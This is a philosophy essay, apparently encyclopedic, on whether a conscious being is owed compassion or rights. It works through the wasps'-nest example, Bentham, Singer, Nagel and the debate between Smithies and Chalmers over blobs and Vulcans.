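# Consciousness and moral patienthood: whether a conscious being is thereby owed compassion or rights

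## Having experience and having a moral claim

A being is a moral patient if it matters, for its own sake, in the moral decisions of others. Many philosophers hold that people owe some concern to any conscious creature, meaning any creature that there is something it is like to be. Jeremy Bentham asked of animals in 1789 whether they can suffer, and many later writers on animal welfare have followed him in using the answer to decide how much animals count. Other philosophers deny that consciousness is tied to moral patienthood, or accept the connection only with conditions.

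A woman who finds a wasps' nest above her back door may have read the research and fully accept that wasps feel pain. She can still ask, without disputing any fact about wasps, why their pain gives them a moral claim on her.

She concedes more than the evidence establishes. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, define pain as an unpleasant subjective experience and separate it from nociception, the unconscious detection and avoidance of harmful stimuli. Insects certainly have nociception, but it is harder to tell whether they have pain. The Chittka Lab's *Insects may feel pain, says growing evidence* describes a survey of more than 300 studies against eight criteria for pain, of which wasps, bees and ants met four. One of the four was a willingness to trade harm against reward. Bumblebees avoided heated feeders when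 every feeder held equally sweet sugar water, but often put up with the heat for sweeter water. *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* reports a later experiment that added a fifth to the criteria met by the order of wasps, bees and ants, but says nobody can yet be certain that such behaviour involves an unpleasant feeling. Even if wasps met all eight criteria, that would support only what the woman has already granted, and her question would remain.

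### The terms

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness. A being is conscious in this sense when there is something it is like to be that being, as there is something it is like to see red or feel dizzy. Some experiences also have valence, meaning that they feel good or bad. Nausea feels bad, for example, while seeing a grey wall mostly feels neither good nor bad. Sentience is the capacity for experiences with valence, so a fish that can feel pain is sentient, while a being that only ever experienced brightness would be conscious but not sentient.

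Writers do not keep to this usage. The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *Sentience and Moral Status* that they use "sentience" to mean consciousness in general, pleasure and pain in particular, or mere sensory responsiveness, with or without experience. The word "sentientism", for the view that consciousness (or, on a narrower version, sentience) determines who has moral status, is ambiguous in the same way. Richard Ryder, the animal-rights campaigner who introduced it, treated "conscious" and "sentient" as equivalent, and remarked that he could have said "consciousism" if that word were not even more horrible. An argument that switches between these meanings will seem to prove more than it does.

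A welfare subject is a being for whom things can go better or worse, such as a dog. A car is not a welfare subject, because rust can ruin it without making things go worse for it.

The remaining terms belong to morality. A being has moral status when it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. On what Chalmers calls the standard view, humans have full status, dogs have partial status (they count, but less) and cups have none. A being with moral status is a moral patient, and so others can wrong it. *Moral Status*, a chapter of DeGrazia and Millum's 2021 book on bioethics, distinguishes wronging someone from acting wrongly. Someone who smashes a beautiful painting may well act wrongly, but she wrongs whoever has a legitimate claim over it, not the canvas. People disagree about whether cruelty to a dog wrongs the dog or only those who care for it. A moral agent is a being that can recognise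 duties and answer for keeping them. Most adults are both agents and patients. A newborn is a patient but not yet an agent, and a wasp could be at most a patient.

A being has a moral claim when someone has a duty to it, rather than just a duty about it. For example, the duty to return a neighbour's bicycle is about the bicycle but is owed to the neighbour. A right is a claim strong enough that ordinary gains to others do not override it. A surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor for his organs, even to save several people. Compassion is concern for another's suffering and a wish to relieve it. Some writers use the word for a feeling and others for a policy of action.

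### From experience to rights, a step at a time

Everyday talk conflates having experience with having a moral claim. Nautilus' *The Moral Importance of Understanding Consciousness* (2017) says that people's conclusions about which beings are conscious determine how they treat animals. Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2016) requires member states to pay full regard to animals' welfare "since animals are sentient beings", but does not explain why sentience warrants that regard. The *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024), which Scientific American reported came from a coalition of scientists, moves from the scientific assessment that conscious experience is a realistic possibility in insects and other animals to the ethical judgment that ignoring this possibility would be irresponsible.

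Spelled out, the inference runs like this:

1. The being is conscious.
2. So it is a welfare subject.
3. So it is a moral patient.
4. So it holds moral claims on others.
5. So it holds rights, and others owe it compassion.

Each "so" needs a premise of its own, because a description of a mind does not by itself state a duty. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review essay in the journal *Ethics*, show this by setting out ethical and scientific theses in pairs. One scientific thesis is that many insects can have at least a millionth as much valenced experience as the average human. Its ethical partner is that people owe concern to each entity in proportion to that capacity. Together the two imply that the interests of the world's insects, some 10<sup>19</sup> of them, vastly outweigh those of humanity. Without the ethical thesis, the scientific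 one yields a conclusion about insect minds and none about anyone's duties. The other pair joins a forecast, that AI systems will soon match humans in conscious practical deliberation, to the principle that beings who can deliberate like that deserve at least equal rights. Again the forecast alone entitles nobody to anything. (G. E. Moore's open-question argument, about whether any natural description can settle what is good, lies close by.)

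Each step from having experience to having a moral claim needs a different premise. Needing a premise doesn't make a step fail, since the premise may be true, even obvious. But a person can accept one premise without accepting the next.

Inferring that a conscious being has welfare requires assuming that its experiences can be good or bad for it. Anyone who grants that the wasp feels pain already accepts this, since pain is unpleasant by definition. The assumption is harder to defend in an example that Chalmers takes from the philosopher Declan Smithies, a blob on the ocean floor that has only occasional experiences of brightness. Smithies thinks that nobody could make the blob's life go better or worse. Chalmers leans the other way. He is confident that a capacity for pleasure or pain suffices for moral status, but only somewhat inclined to say the same of bare sensation.

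The woman with the nest disputes the step from welfare to moral status. DeGrazia and Millum defend it briefly. They write that if an act would cause suffering, that seems to be a reason against doing it, and that they see no compelling reason to deny the moral importance of any being's interests. This puts the burden of proof on whoever would exclude a being. She would put it on the other side, and ask first why she should care about a wasp's welfare. Who bears the burden is itself a moral question, so more studies of insect behaviour won't settle it. A defender of the wasp also needs a reason for gentleness that is for the wasp's own sake. Kant held that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it may lead them to mistreat other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* points out that such reasons are for the sake of those other people, and so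 do not give the animal moral status.

Suppose she comes to agree that the wasp's pain matters for the wasp's own sake. Does the wasp then have a claim on her? The definition of a moral patient implies that it does, with the phrase "and so others can wrong it", but that inference rests on an assumption. For a utilitarian, a being counts when its pleasures and pains go into the sum that determines which act is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that utilitarians may add that people owe it to the being to count its pleasures and pains, and wrong it by leaving them out, but that nothing in their approach requires this addition. An older version of the entry made the possibility of being wronged part of moral status; the revision ties it to non-utilitarian views.

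McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, imagines "unconnected individuals", which feel pleasure and pain but have no memory, desires, hopes or fears, and so no psychological link to their own past or future. When such a being suffers, there is a reason to stop the suffering for its own sake. Yet McMahan finds it "scarcely intelligible" that anyone could wrong the being over and above harming it, because it is little more than the place where the suffering happens. He says it has moral standing but lacks moral status, using "moral status" more narrowly than usual. If he is right, suffering can matter even when the sufferer has no claim on anybody. Bumblebees in a Chittka Lab experiment remembered which feeders were hot, so if wasps resemble them, it is doubtful that a wasp fits McMahan's description.

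Having rights requires still more. Philosophers dispute what a right fundamentally is, but DeGrazia and Millum hold that rights block appeals to the greater good. They think persons have rights because persons understand their lives as something like a story that continues through time. Beings with less awareness of themselves over time have rights that others may override more easily. Sentient beings with no self-awareness have, to a first approximation, no rights, though their pain counts equally with anyone else's comparable pain. So on this view one may hurt such an animal moderately if that is the only way to spare another individual a greater harm.

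Compassion doesn't always depend on believing that a creature has a moral claim, since people can pity a creature that they think has no rights. Compassion can also be a feeling or a policy of taking a creature's welfare seriously, and a person can have the policy without much of the feeling. In Asterisk's *The Case for Insect Consciousness*, a philosopher who devotes a lot of time to research on insect welfare calls the apparent evidence for insect pain "uncomfortably strong", yet admits that "it's hard to feel much for flies".

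### Some reason, and what to do in the end

A being's pain can give some reason to spare it without settling what to do. The European Union's article requires regard for animals, but it also requires respect for member states' laws and customs, including religious rites. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the presumption against killing a being with full moral status as extremely strong, but allows that the lives of a very large number of others might override it. Even then, the presumption would still matter, for example by giving a reason to regret the circumstances that called for the killing.

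In a case McMahan describes with purely illustrative numbers, an unconnected individual's suffering has a badness of 100, a person's has a badness of 90, and only one can be prevented. On badness alone, the unconnected individual takes priority. If the person's moral status doubles the strength of the reason to help, the person's 90 counts as 180 and the person takes priority, though there is still a reason to help the unconnected individual. McMahan suspects that simple addition describes the effect of moral status better than multiplication.

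So the woman at the back door could accept that the wasps have a claim on her and still destroy the nest, say because her child is allergic to stings. Even if the child's safety outweighs the wasps' claim, that claim gives her a reason to pay a little more for a pesticide that kills quickly. She would have no such reason if the wasps had no claim and nobody else were affected. Pesticides often kill insects by paralysis or asphyxiation, sometimes over several days, and the Chittka Lab recommends developing faster ones.

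### Necessary and sufficient

The claim in question is that consciousness is sufficient for moral patienthood, meaning that people owe something to any conscious being just because it is conscious. A sufficient condition guarantees a result, while a necessary condition is one the result cannot occur without. Rain is sufficient for a wet lawn but not necessary, since a sprinkler can also wet it.

Much of the literature is about the converse question, whether anything could matter morally without being conscious. Chalmers imagines "zombies", beings as much like humans as possible but with no experience, and judges that one should save a single conscious human from a runaway trolley rather than five zombies. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that autonomy could ground moral standing in a being that has no welfare. Even if either is right, that wouldn't settle whether a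 being is owed compassion or rights because it is conscious.

Two extreme theories of mind help to distinguish the claim that consciousness is sufficient for moral status from the claim that it is necessary. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that if panpsychism is true, everything is conscious, so consciousness cannot be sufficient for moral status unless everything, including gravel, has moral status. If illusionists and eliminativists are right that nothing is conscious in the relevant sense, consciousness cannot be necessary for moral status unless nobody has moral status.

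They call the debates "far from settled" and sort philosophers into three groups: those who hold consciousness sufficient for moral status, those who hold it necessary, and those who hold it to be neither. The first group includes Elizabeth Harman, who argues in *The Ever Conscious View and the Contingency of Moral Status* (2020) that a living being has moral status throughout its life if and only if it is conscious at some point in that life, even for a moment. The second includes Peter Singer, who wrote *Animal Liberation*. For the third, they cite Sinnott-Armstrong's own work with Vincent Conitzer. In *How Much Moral Status Could Artificial Intelligence Ever Achieve?* (2021), the two propose that an entity has different degrees of moral status with respect to different moral reasons, in different circumstances and for different purposes, so knowing whether it is conscious would not give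 a single yes-or-no answer about its moral status.

The groups overlap more than the sorting suggests. Harman's phrase "just in case" means that consciousness is necessary as well as sufficient. DeGrazia, whom the essay lists beside Singer, holds with Millum that all and only sentient beings have moral status, which sounds like a sufficiency view. But Shepherd, who distinguishes six positions in *Non-human moral status*, shows that if sentience is what suffices, consciousness alone does not, because a conscious being might have no pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Shepherd also classifies Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer differently, among those who think consciousness is unnecessary but perhaps sufficient. The passage he quotes from them, about an AI that feels nothing but might still have a right to freedom, bears only on necessity. Fewer people therefore deny sufficiency outright than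 the number of sceptics about consciousness would suggest. In *Consciousness ain't all that*, for example, Levy (2024) allows that consciousness may be sufficient for some moral value but argues that it may contribute relatively little.

On views that require feeling or desire, a being can be conscious without having a welfare. Views based on mental function, like Levy's, keep the link between consciousness and welfare but give experience only a small role. On views based on agreement, rational agency or membership, a being can have a welfare without having a moral claim. If ethics is a device that serves the fitness of groups, welfare doesn't by itself confer moral status, because a creature's pain counts only where counting it helps the group.

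## The case that being conscious is enough

The best-known answer to the woman with the wasps' nest comes from Bentham's discussion of law in *A Utilitarian View*, an excerpt from his 1789 book on morals and legislation. He says the law protects human beings but classes other animals with things because laws grew out of "mutual fear", and animals were less able than people to make anyone afraid. That explains their exclusion but doesn't justify it. He thinks the number of an animal's legs, the hairiness of its skin and the way its spine ends are no better reasons for abandoning it to a tormentor than skin colour, which he says the French had already rejected as a reason to abandon a person to one. He doesn't accept reason or speech as a justification either, since a grown horse or dog has more of both than a month-old infant. Even if it had less, he adds, that would make no difference, because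 the question to ask is "Can they suffer?"

Bentham thought people may kill animals for food because people are better off for it and the animals "are never the worse", since they do not dread the future as people do and death at human hands is usually quicker than death in the wild. He thought people may also kill animals that molest them, which presumably includes wasps nesting above a back door. But he could find no reason to allow people to torment animals. Bentham's *Letter to the editor of the Morning Chronicle*, from 1825, applies the same test to experiments. He doesn't object to causing dogs pain for a definite medical purpose with a fair prospect of success, but he calls it cruelty to knowingly cause pain in "any being whatsoever" without the prospect of a greater good. He would therefore count a wasp's pain, but many other considerations could outweigh it.

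### Equal consideration

Peter Singer took over Bentham's question and joined it to a principle of equality, that "we ought to give equal consideration to like interests". The philosopher Andrew Lee (2022), in *Speciesism and Sentientism*, states the principle more exactly. A being's interests are whatever raises or lowers its welfare, and two interests are equal when they change their owners' welfare by the same amount. If a human and an octopus have pains that set them back equally, neither pain matters more than the other. With its assumptions written out, Singer's argument runs roughly as follows:

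1. A being that can suffer or enjoy itself has interests, at the very least an interest in not suffering.
2. If a being has interests, others ought to take them into account.
3. Equal interests count equally, whoever has them.
4. A difference of species, like a difference of race or sex, does not by itself make two interests unequal.
5. So every being that can suffer has moral status, and its suffering counts as much as the like suffering of a human.

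One of the conclusion's two parts, that every being that can suffer has moral status, follows from the first two premises alone. Someone who thought that an octopus's pain counted for slightly less than an equal human pain could still accept this part.

Most of the controversy has been about equality. Lee mentions two objections to it from other philosophers: that deserved suffering seems to matter less than undeserved suffering, and that the welfare of the worse off seems to matter more than that of the better off. Neither helps the woman at the back door much, because she disputes the premise that others ought to take every being's interests into account. Singer supports his view mainly by comparing speciesism with racism and sexism. He argues that speciesists follow the same pattern as racists, who give less weight to the interests of people outside their own race. This is a good argument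 against anyone who discounts the wasp's interests merely because it is a wasp. But it shows only that some grounds for discounting an interest are bad, and she might have a different ground, such as that wasps can't take part in any arrangement of mutual restraint.

Singer's argument also does not cover every possible conscious being. He sets the boundary at the capacity to suffer or experience enjoyment, and holds that without it there is nothing to take into account. His argument would therefore exclude a conscious creature whose experiences were all neutral.

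### The badness of pain

Thomas Nagel (1980), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, thinks that anyone who knows what pain is already knows why they should take a stranger's interests into account, or even a wasp's. He imagines a man in hospital with severe burns. The man sees why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why his groaning neighbour's pain gives the neighbour a reason to take one. But he asks how the neighbour's pain could give *him* a reason to want the neighbour to have one. Nagel calls this question "crazy", because the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the man's own, and its awfulness gives the man a reason to want it relieved.

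On its own this looks like a bare assertion. Nagel (1986) gives more of the argument in *The View from Nowhere*. A person in agony wants it to stop and thinks she has a reason to make it stop. That reason seems to come from what the agony is like. Her most primitive sense of how bad it is doesn't involve the thought that the agony is *hers*. So if she considers the pain as one event among others in the world, she can still see everything that made it bad, and she should still judge that it ought not to go on, "whoever is having it". Philosophers call a reason that holds for everyone agent-neutral. An agent-relative reason, such as a father's reason to go to his daughter's school play, holds only for people who have a particular relation to the matter.

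George Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that the equal awfulness of everyone's pain does not show that any pain is bad agent-neutrally, unless there is reason to think the awfulness is itself agent-neutral. Perhaps each person's pain is awful for that person and gives a reason only to them. This could be true even if the experience of pain doesn't include the thought that it is "mine". A driver who sees a red light may think only "stop", without thinking that the light faces her and not the cross traffic, yet the light gives a reason to stop only to the drivers it faces.

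Nagel's argument still has some force. In *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, Stuart Rachels (2002) examines several arguments from Nagel's work against ethical egoism, the view that one person's suffering does not by itself give anyone else a reason to act. He concludes that all but one "fail utterly". The exception is the argument from introspection. When a person in pain attends to it, she seems to have a reason to end it that doesn't depend on its being hers. Rachels thinks this provides some grounds for rejecting egoism, though it falls well short of refuting it.

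But few people who doubt that a wasp has a claim on them are egoists. The woman would presumably agree that a burnt stranger's agony gives her a reason to fetch a nurse. If so, she already accepts that pain can give reasons to people who don't feel it, and she needs to explain why the stranger's pain gives her one while the wasp's doesn't. She could say that the stranger is a fellow human, or that he would do the same for her. Either answer makes her reason for helping him depend partly on who he is, not just on what he is going through. This part of Nagel's case seems the hardest to reject, because most people who imagine the burns ward don't feel they need to know anything about the man in the next bed beyond his pain.

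Even if the argument succeeds completely, it gives us a reason to want the wasp's pain to stop without establishing that the wasp has a claim to relief. Nagel reaches his conclusion by arguing that it doesn't matter whose pain it is. Whether others owe relief to the one in pain needs a further argument. We can't simply assume they do, because the suffering of McMahan's unconnected individuals matters even though nobody can wrong them.

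### From consciousness to welfare

The argument from welfare begins with Lee's claim, in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, that being conscious is what makes something a welfare subject. By "conscious" he means having the capacity for consciousness, so someone in a dreamless sleep still qualifies. If welfare subjects also have moral status, then every conscious being has moral status, including any that never feels pleasure or pain.

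Lee's evidence for the first step comes mostly from the questions people ask about welfare, such as whether somebody has a life worth living, whether she is better off than somebody else, and how desirable it would be to be in her position. These questions make sense about a dog, but not about a houseplant or Microsoft. Death fits the same pattern. Some philosophers think that a person is identical to her body, and so may go on existing for a while as a corpse, but they needn't think that the corpse, which has lost the capacity for consciousness, can do well or badly. Some people think that slander can harm the dead. Lee replies that if a person no longer exists after death, the only possible victim is the person as she was before it, when she was conscious.

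He wants an explanation, not just a correlation. Everything that has a welfare is presumably made of atoms, yet nobody thinks that being made of atoms matters morally. He suggests that consciousness is different because welfare concerns how good things are *for* a subject, and so there has to be a subject. He calls this last thought speculative.

The houseplant, the company and the corpse all lack both consciousness and a welfare. They are good evidence that *only* conscious beings have a welfare, but the claim that *all* conscious beings have one would need support from different cases. The hard cases are beings whose experience contains nothing good or bad. Lee counts them as welfare subjects whose level is zero. He concedes that this is not obviously true, but asks readers to accept it because his theory does well on the clearer cases. This problem doesn't arise for creatures that feel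 pain, since their experience contains something bad.

Lee offers very little argument for the second step, from welfare to moral status, because he thinks nearly everyone accepts it. He quotes Roger Crisp's remark that a theory on which welfare "just does not matter" would "be given no credence at all". Crisp is surely right, but someone can reject that theory and still think that only some beings' welfare matters. The remark therefore supports the second step less than it appears to, and Lee's remaining support is the widespread agreement he reports.

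In *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, Willem van der Deijl (2025) uses "sentience" to mean consciousness in general, and asks what about it would confer moral status. One answer is that consciousness is valuable to whoever has it. He objects with the example of Peaks, a being whose wonderful and horrendous experiences exactly cancel out. Peaks' experience has no net value to Peaks, but it would be absurd to conclude that Peaks doesn't matter.

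A more common answer is that consciousness brings a capacity for welfare. Van der Deijl objects that capacities come in degrees, but a being either has moral status or lacks it. A tree can grow leaves, for example, and an acorn has the same capacity more remotely. If a remote capacity is enough, a frozen embryo has moral status before it has felt anything. If the capacity must be immediate, people lose their moral status whenever an illness leaves them temporarily unable to feel anything good or bad. His own answer, which is close to Lee's, is that if there is something it is like to be a being, then it is good, bad or neutral to be that being, so it has a level of welfare.

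Harman holds that a being has moral status if it is conscious at any point in its life. This avoids the problem with capacities because it relies on actual consciousness rather than the capacity for it. On this view, a sleeping person has moral status because she was awake yesterday. A person in an irreversible coma also keeps her moral status, although on Lee's account she is no longer a welfare subject.

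The odd results concern the beginning of life. Suppose that wasps are conscious and their eggs are not. On Harman's view, an egg that will hatch into a feeling wasp already has moral status, while an egg that the woman destroys before it has felt anything never had any. Whether the egg matters depends on what she does to it. Some people will find that unacceptable, since her own act seems to settle whether there was anything to object to. A defender can answer that the first egg's life will include experiences and the second's never will, so it would be strange if the two had the same status. In any case, the puzzle is about when moral status begins, and on all these views a wasp that is feeling pain now has it.

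### Whether favouring the conscious is a prejudice

Shelly Kagan, in a passage that Lee quotes, turns Singer's comparison with racism against him. Kagan points out that Singer counts only the interests of sentient beings. If favouring one's own species is a prejudice, Kagan argues, favouring the sentient should be just as much a prejudice. Singer might answer that almost everyone finds sentience morally relevant, but almost everyone also finds being human morally relevant.

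Lee accepts that the charge against sentientism resembles the charge against speciesism. A speciesist holds that human interests matter more than the equal interests of other animals, which violates the principle of equality. A sentientist is likewise accused of holding that the interests of conscious beings matter more than the equal interests of things that are not conscious. Lee replies that this misdescribes sentientists, who are not ranking two sets of interests. He argues that some non-humans clearly have interests, whereas no non-conscious thing clearly does. By "clearly" he means that almost everyone agrees. He finds only one contemporary philosopher, R. G. Frey, who argued that only humans have interests, and Frey later seemed to drop the idea.

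Some things that aren't conscious may seem to have interests. Plants do well in sunlight and badly when someone uproots them, but livers and beehives also do well or badly, and few people think that a liver has a welfare of its own. Machines are perhaps a more serious case. Van der Deijl notes that on most theories some of the things that make a life go well, such as knowledge and achievement, don't obviously require experience, and that a computer seems to know things and a robot may beat the best human player at Go. Lee answers that for each of the standard goods, some philosophers have argued that nobody can have it without consciousness. That leaves the question open, which is enough for his claim that the sentientist has a lighter burden of proof than the speciesist. He doesn't claim to have shown that sentientism is true.

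His reply seems right as far as it goes, though it is uncomfortable to rely on wide agreement about moral status, since when Bentham wrote, the law in many places still treated slaves as it treated animals. Kagan's charge also matters less here than it first appears to, because it concerns only the exclusion of non-conscious things. Someone could accept it completely, start counting the interests of plants and machines, and still believe that every conscious being has moral status.

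### The premises in dispute

Anyone who thinks a being can be conscious and still have no claim on others must reject one of the steps above, and philosophers have rejected different ones. In *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status*, DeGrazia (2020) denies that consciousness alone makes something a welfare subject. He suggests that a robot that perceived, thought and remembered but cared about nothing would have no interests and no moral status, and that people might admire it only as they admire a rainbow.

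Philosophers who stress mental function, such as Levy, doubt that a being matters morally mainly because of how its experiences feel. Nagel assumes that it does when he answers the man in the burns ward by saying that pain is awful.

Those who base moral claims on agreement, rational agency or membership deny Singer's premise that others ought to take into account the interests of any being that has them, or they deny that doing so means owing the being anything. Bentham noticed a cruder version of the appeal to agreement when he remarked on mutual fear. He thought mutual fear explained why the law was unjust to animals, whereas a contract theorist may think that something similar, based on agreement instead of fear, explains what justice is.

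An evolutionary account of ethics gives a reason to doubt the judgment that pain should stop, whoever feels it. People may find that judgment obvious because groups whose members cared about one another's pain outlasted groups whose members did not. If so, its obviousness is poor evidence that it holds for wasps.

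## Minds that experience but neither feel nor want

The narrowest way to separate consciousness from moral status is to describe a conscious being that has no stake in anything. The woman with the wasps' nest can't use this argument, because she has already granted that wasps feel pain. But if the argument works, anyone who defends the wasp has to appeal to its pain, because consciousness alone would not matter morally.

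The usual example is a blob on the ocean floor. Chalmers's blob experiences only brightness. The Blob in Smithies's *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status* can't move itself, but it perceives its surroundings and can even think "That is red." It never feels pleased or displeased about anything, including its own continued existence.

*Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, by Shepherd, quotes a simpler case from Andrew Lee. Two worlds contain one creature each. The first creature experiences only slight brightness, and the second experiences nothing. Lee and Shepherd both judge that neither world contains anything valuable for its own sake.

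That judgment about value doesn't settle whether the first creature has moral status. In *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?*, Lee (2018) says he makes no claim about the moral significance of consciousness, and he later counts beings of this kind as welfare subjects whose welfare is zero. So a person could agree with him about the brightness and still think the creature has moral status. But it is hard to say what anyone would owe it, because if nothing could make its life better or worse, nobody could do anything for its sake.

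### What could be good for a blob

Smithies thinks the Blob has no level of welfare at all, not even zero. He starts from Peter Railton's idea, known as the resonance constraint, that what is good for someone must have some connection with what that person would find attractive, at least if rational and aware. Railton thought that a theory without this connection would give "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Smithies argues that because the Blob is indifferent to red objects, moving them closer doesn't benefit it and taking them away doesn't harm it. He thinks that even destroying the Blob would not harm it.

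An obvious reply is that destroying the Blob deprives it of consciousness, which is good to have. Thomas Nagel once held a similar view. In a 1979 passage that Lee quotes, he says that if one sets aside everything that makes experience better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive". In one argument for this view, the devil offers someone great wealth and success in exchange for all her experience. Most people would refuse. Lee points out that they would be giving up pleasure, beauty and love, so the refusal doesn't show that they value consciousness itself. He adds that a philosopher in Hell, where every life is endless pain and fear, might conclude by similar reasoning that consciousness itself is bad.

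Smithies adds two cases. If an accident were about to leave him in a permanent coma, he wouldn't care whether he spent it unconscious or with one monotonous tune going round in his head. If consciousness were worth having in itself, a creature that felt nothing but a sufficiently mild pain would be better off than if it were unconscious, which seems wrong.

Chalmers is inclined to reject the resonance constraint. He thinks consciousness can be valuable for a being that has no attitude towards it, perhaps because any experience puts the being in some sort of meaningful contact with the world. He adds that even if the constraint is true, a sufficiently rational blob would find its experience attractive. This second reply is doubtful. Railton's proviso about being rational and aware makes sense for a person who has overlooked something or got the facts wrong. But a blob that found things attractive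 would have gained a capacity the original blob lacks, so what is good for it may not be good for the original.

Smithies's full argument goes beyond the blob:

1. A being is a welfare subject only if it has intrinsic desires, or other favourable attitudes, that give it justifying reasons to act.
2. Such attitudes give reasons only by disposing the being to feel pleasure in what they are about.
3. So a being with no disposition to feel pleasure is not a welfare subject.
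4. Only welfare subjects have moral status.
5. So a being with no disposition to feel pleasure has no moral status.

An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. In Smithies's example, a man who takes a long walk in the heat to buy beer wants the beer for its own sake and the walk only as a means to it. Read strictly, the conclusion would exclude a creature that could suffer but never enjoy anything. Smithies can't intend that, since he states his own view in terms of "pleasure or displeasure".

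Many philosophers believe that only conscious beings have a welfare but find it hard to say why, especially if they think that friendship or achievement can make a life better in ways that go beyond experience. Smithies thinks his argument also helps here. He claims that nothing can matter *for* a being unless something matters *to* it, and that this requires the capacity for pleasure or displeasure. If he is right, the reason stones and plants have no welfare also applies to any conscious beings that lack this capacity. Chalmers suggests instead that things can be meaningful only to a conscious being, though he admits this is speculative.

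### Vulcans

The first premise is enough to exclude the blob, but the second would exclude far more capable beings. Chalmers uses such beings to argue that Smithies has drawn the line in the wrong place. His "philosophical Vulcans" perceive, think and act, but have no pleasant or unpleasant experiences. They may want to advance science or help the people around them because they judge these things important, but they don't enjoy succeeding or feel bad about failing.

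Chalmers thinks one should not kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human from a runaway trolley, and that killing a Vulcan to save an hour's drive would be "monstrous". He wouldn't choose to become a Vulcan, because he thinks their experience is badly impoverished. But he judges that their lives matter about as much as human lives do, and in the same way.

DeGrazia, in a passage that Shepherd discusses, reaches a different judgment about imaginary angels who have no feelings and who do certain things simply because those things are right. He denies that these angels have moral status, because they don't care emotionally whether they achieve their aims, and so seem to have nothing at stake. Shepherd finds both judgments somewhat compelling, because Vulcans can seem like a computer that solves hard problems and that nobody need worry about turning off, yet it is also difficult to believe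 that their lives contain nothing of value.

Vulcans are hard to imagine accurately. Even Mr Spock from *Star Trek* has too much feeling to be one in this sense. Smithies warns against imagining them as lacking only bodily pleasures and pains. He adapts an example of an injured motorcyclist whose anaesthetic has removed every bodily sensation, but who is still pleased to have survived. A Vulcan in his position wouldn't be pleased. Vulcans also wouldn't feel longing, dread or amusement, since Smithies thinks these all involve pleasure or displeasure.

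Smithies also explains why it seems wrong to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive. It would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a great painting to save an hour, although neither has moral status. They matter because of what they mean to beings that do have it, and the same could be true of Vulcans. Chalmers replies that we can stipulate that the Vulcan's death affects nobody else, and killing it still seems about as bad as killing a human. This seems to answer the rainforest comparison for anyone who shares the intuition. But the intuition is strongest for Vulcans who have families and careers and talk as people do, and those details make it easy to forget that they neither feel nor want anything.

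Chalmers's second argument depends less on imagining a Vulcan's inner life. Some people have a much narrower emotional range than others. Suppose some people's pleasures and pains were all tiny. If these people matter about as much as everyone else, it is hard to see how the tiny difference between them and Vulcans could matter so much morally. If they matter only a fraction as much, presumably real people with muted feelings matter less than people with intense ones, which Chalmers is also inclined to call monstrous.

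Smithies could choose the first option and say that a small capacity differs in kind from none, much as having even one child makes a person a parent. That would explain why the line falls at zero, but not fully why people just above it count as much as everyone else. If things matter to a being only because it feels pleasure and displeasure, one would expect them to matter only slightly to people who feel only slight pleasure, and those people's deaths to be a smaller loss. He would have to add that moral status doesn't vary with how much a being has at stake. Many people believe this about one another, but the argument from resonance doesn't support it.

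### Wanting without liking

Smithies's second premise is, in effect, that Vulcans don't really want anything. Some philosophers hold that to desire something is, at least in part, to be disposed to feel pleasure at the thought of getting it. On that view Vulcans have no desires, and if interests require desires, they have no interests either.

Chalmers finds this hard to believe, since people do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure. He also cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who in 1996 distinguished "wanting", which is motivation, from "liking", which is pleasure. According to Chalmers, neuroscientists argue that the two depend on different systems and that each can occur without the other. He infers that a being could in principle be motivated without any capacity for pleasure.

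The inference goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because a brain in which one system sometimes works alone still has both systems. The larger difficulty is that Smithies can accept all of the neuroscience, since he agrees that Vulcans could be motivated but denies that motivation is enough for the kind of desire that gives someone a reason to act.

Smithies's main example comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want music or news, he gets no pleasure from turning radios on, and a silent radio doesn't bother him. His behaviour is not a reflex, because he acts on his beliefs and, for example, won't press a button if he thinks it will set off a bomb. Quinn and Smithies think he has no reason to turn on a radio, even when doing so has no downside. Smithies concludes that the man doesn't desire to turn on radios, and that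 turning one on is in no way good for him. He thinks a Vulcan scientist is in the same position with regard to science.

Chalmers is inclined to say the man does want to turn on radios and has at least a weak reason to. Either way, he thinks Vulcans are different, because they judge their goals worth pursuing. He separates desires based on feeling, such as wanting a good meal, from desires based on a judgment of importance, and holds that the second kind matters morally about as much as the first.

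Smithies answers that a judgment of importance can't be the source of a reason to act. An unjustified judgment gives no such reason, and if the judgment is justified, the reason comes from whatever justifies it. He thinks pleasure can stop this regress because one can be pleased about something for no further reason. Chalmers replies that the same reasoning would threaten beliefs about mathematics, and that philosophers have familiar ways to deal with the problem, such as allowing some beliefs to be justified without support from anything else.

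Chalmers seems to have the stronger argument. A Vulcan doctor who sees a child with a dangerous fever surely has a reason to treat her, even if the thought of her recovery gives him no pleasure. Smithies can agree, since he leaves open that morality gives people reasons that have nothing to do with their desires. But he must deny that the child's recovery is good *for the doctor*. That is much more plausible than denying that the doctor has a reason to treat her, and it would be enough to show that the doctor isn't a welfare subject.

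Whether the doctor would then lack moral status depends on the fourth step of Smithies's argument, which he takes from Chalmers without defending it. Smithies says that anyone who rejects this step can read the dispute as being about welfare instead. Mogensen does reject it. If he is right about autonomy, others could wrong a Vulcan by wrecking its life's work, even if this didn't make the Vulcan worse off. Shepherd sees a problem with defending Vulcans by appeal to their goals and agency, because beings with no experience at all might have these too.

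### Motivation, and thought without motivation

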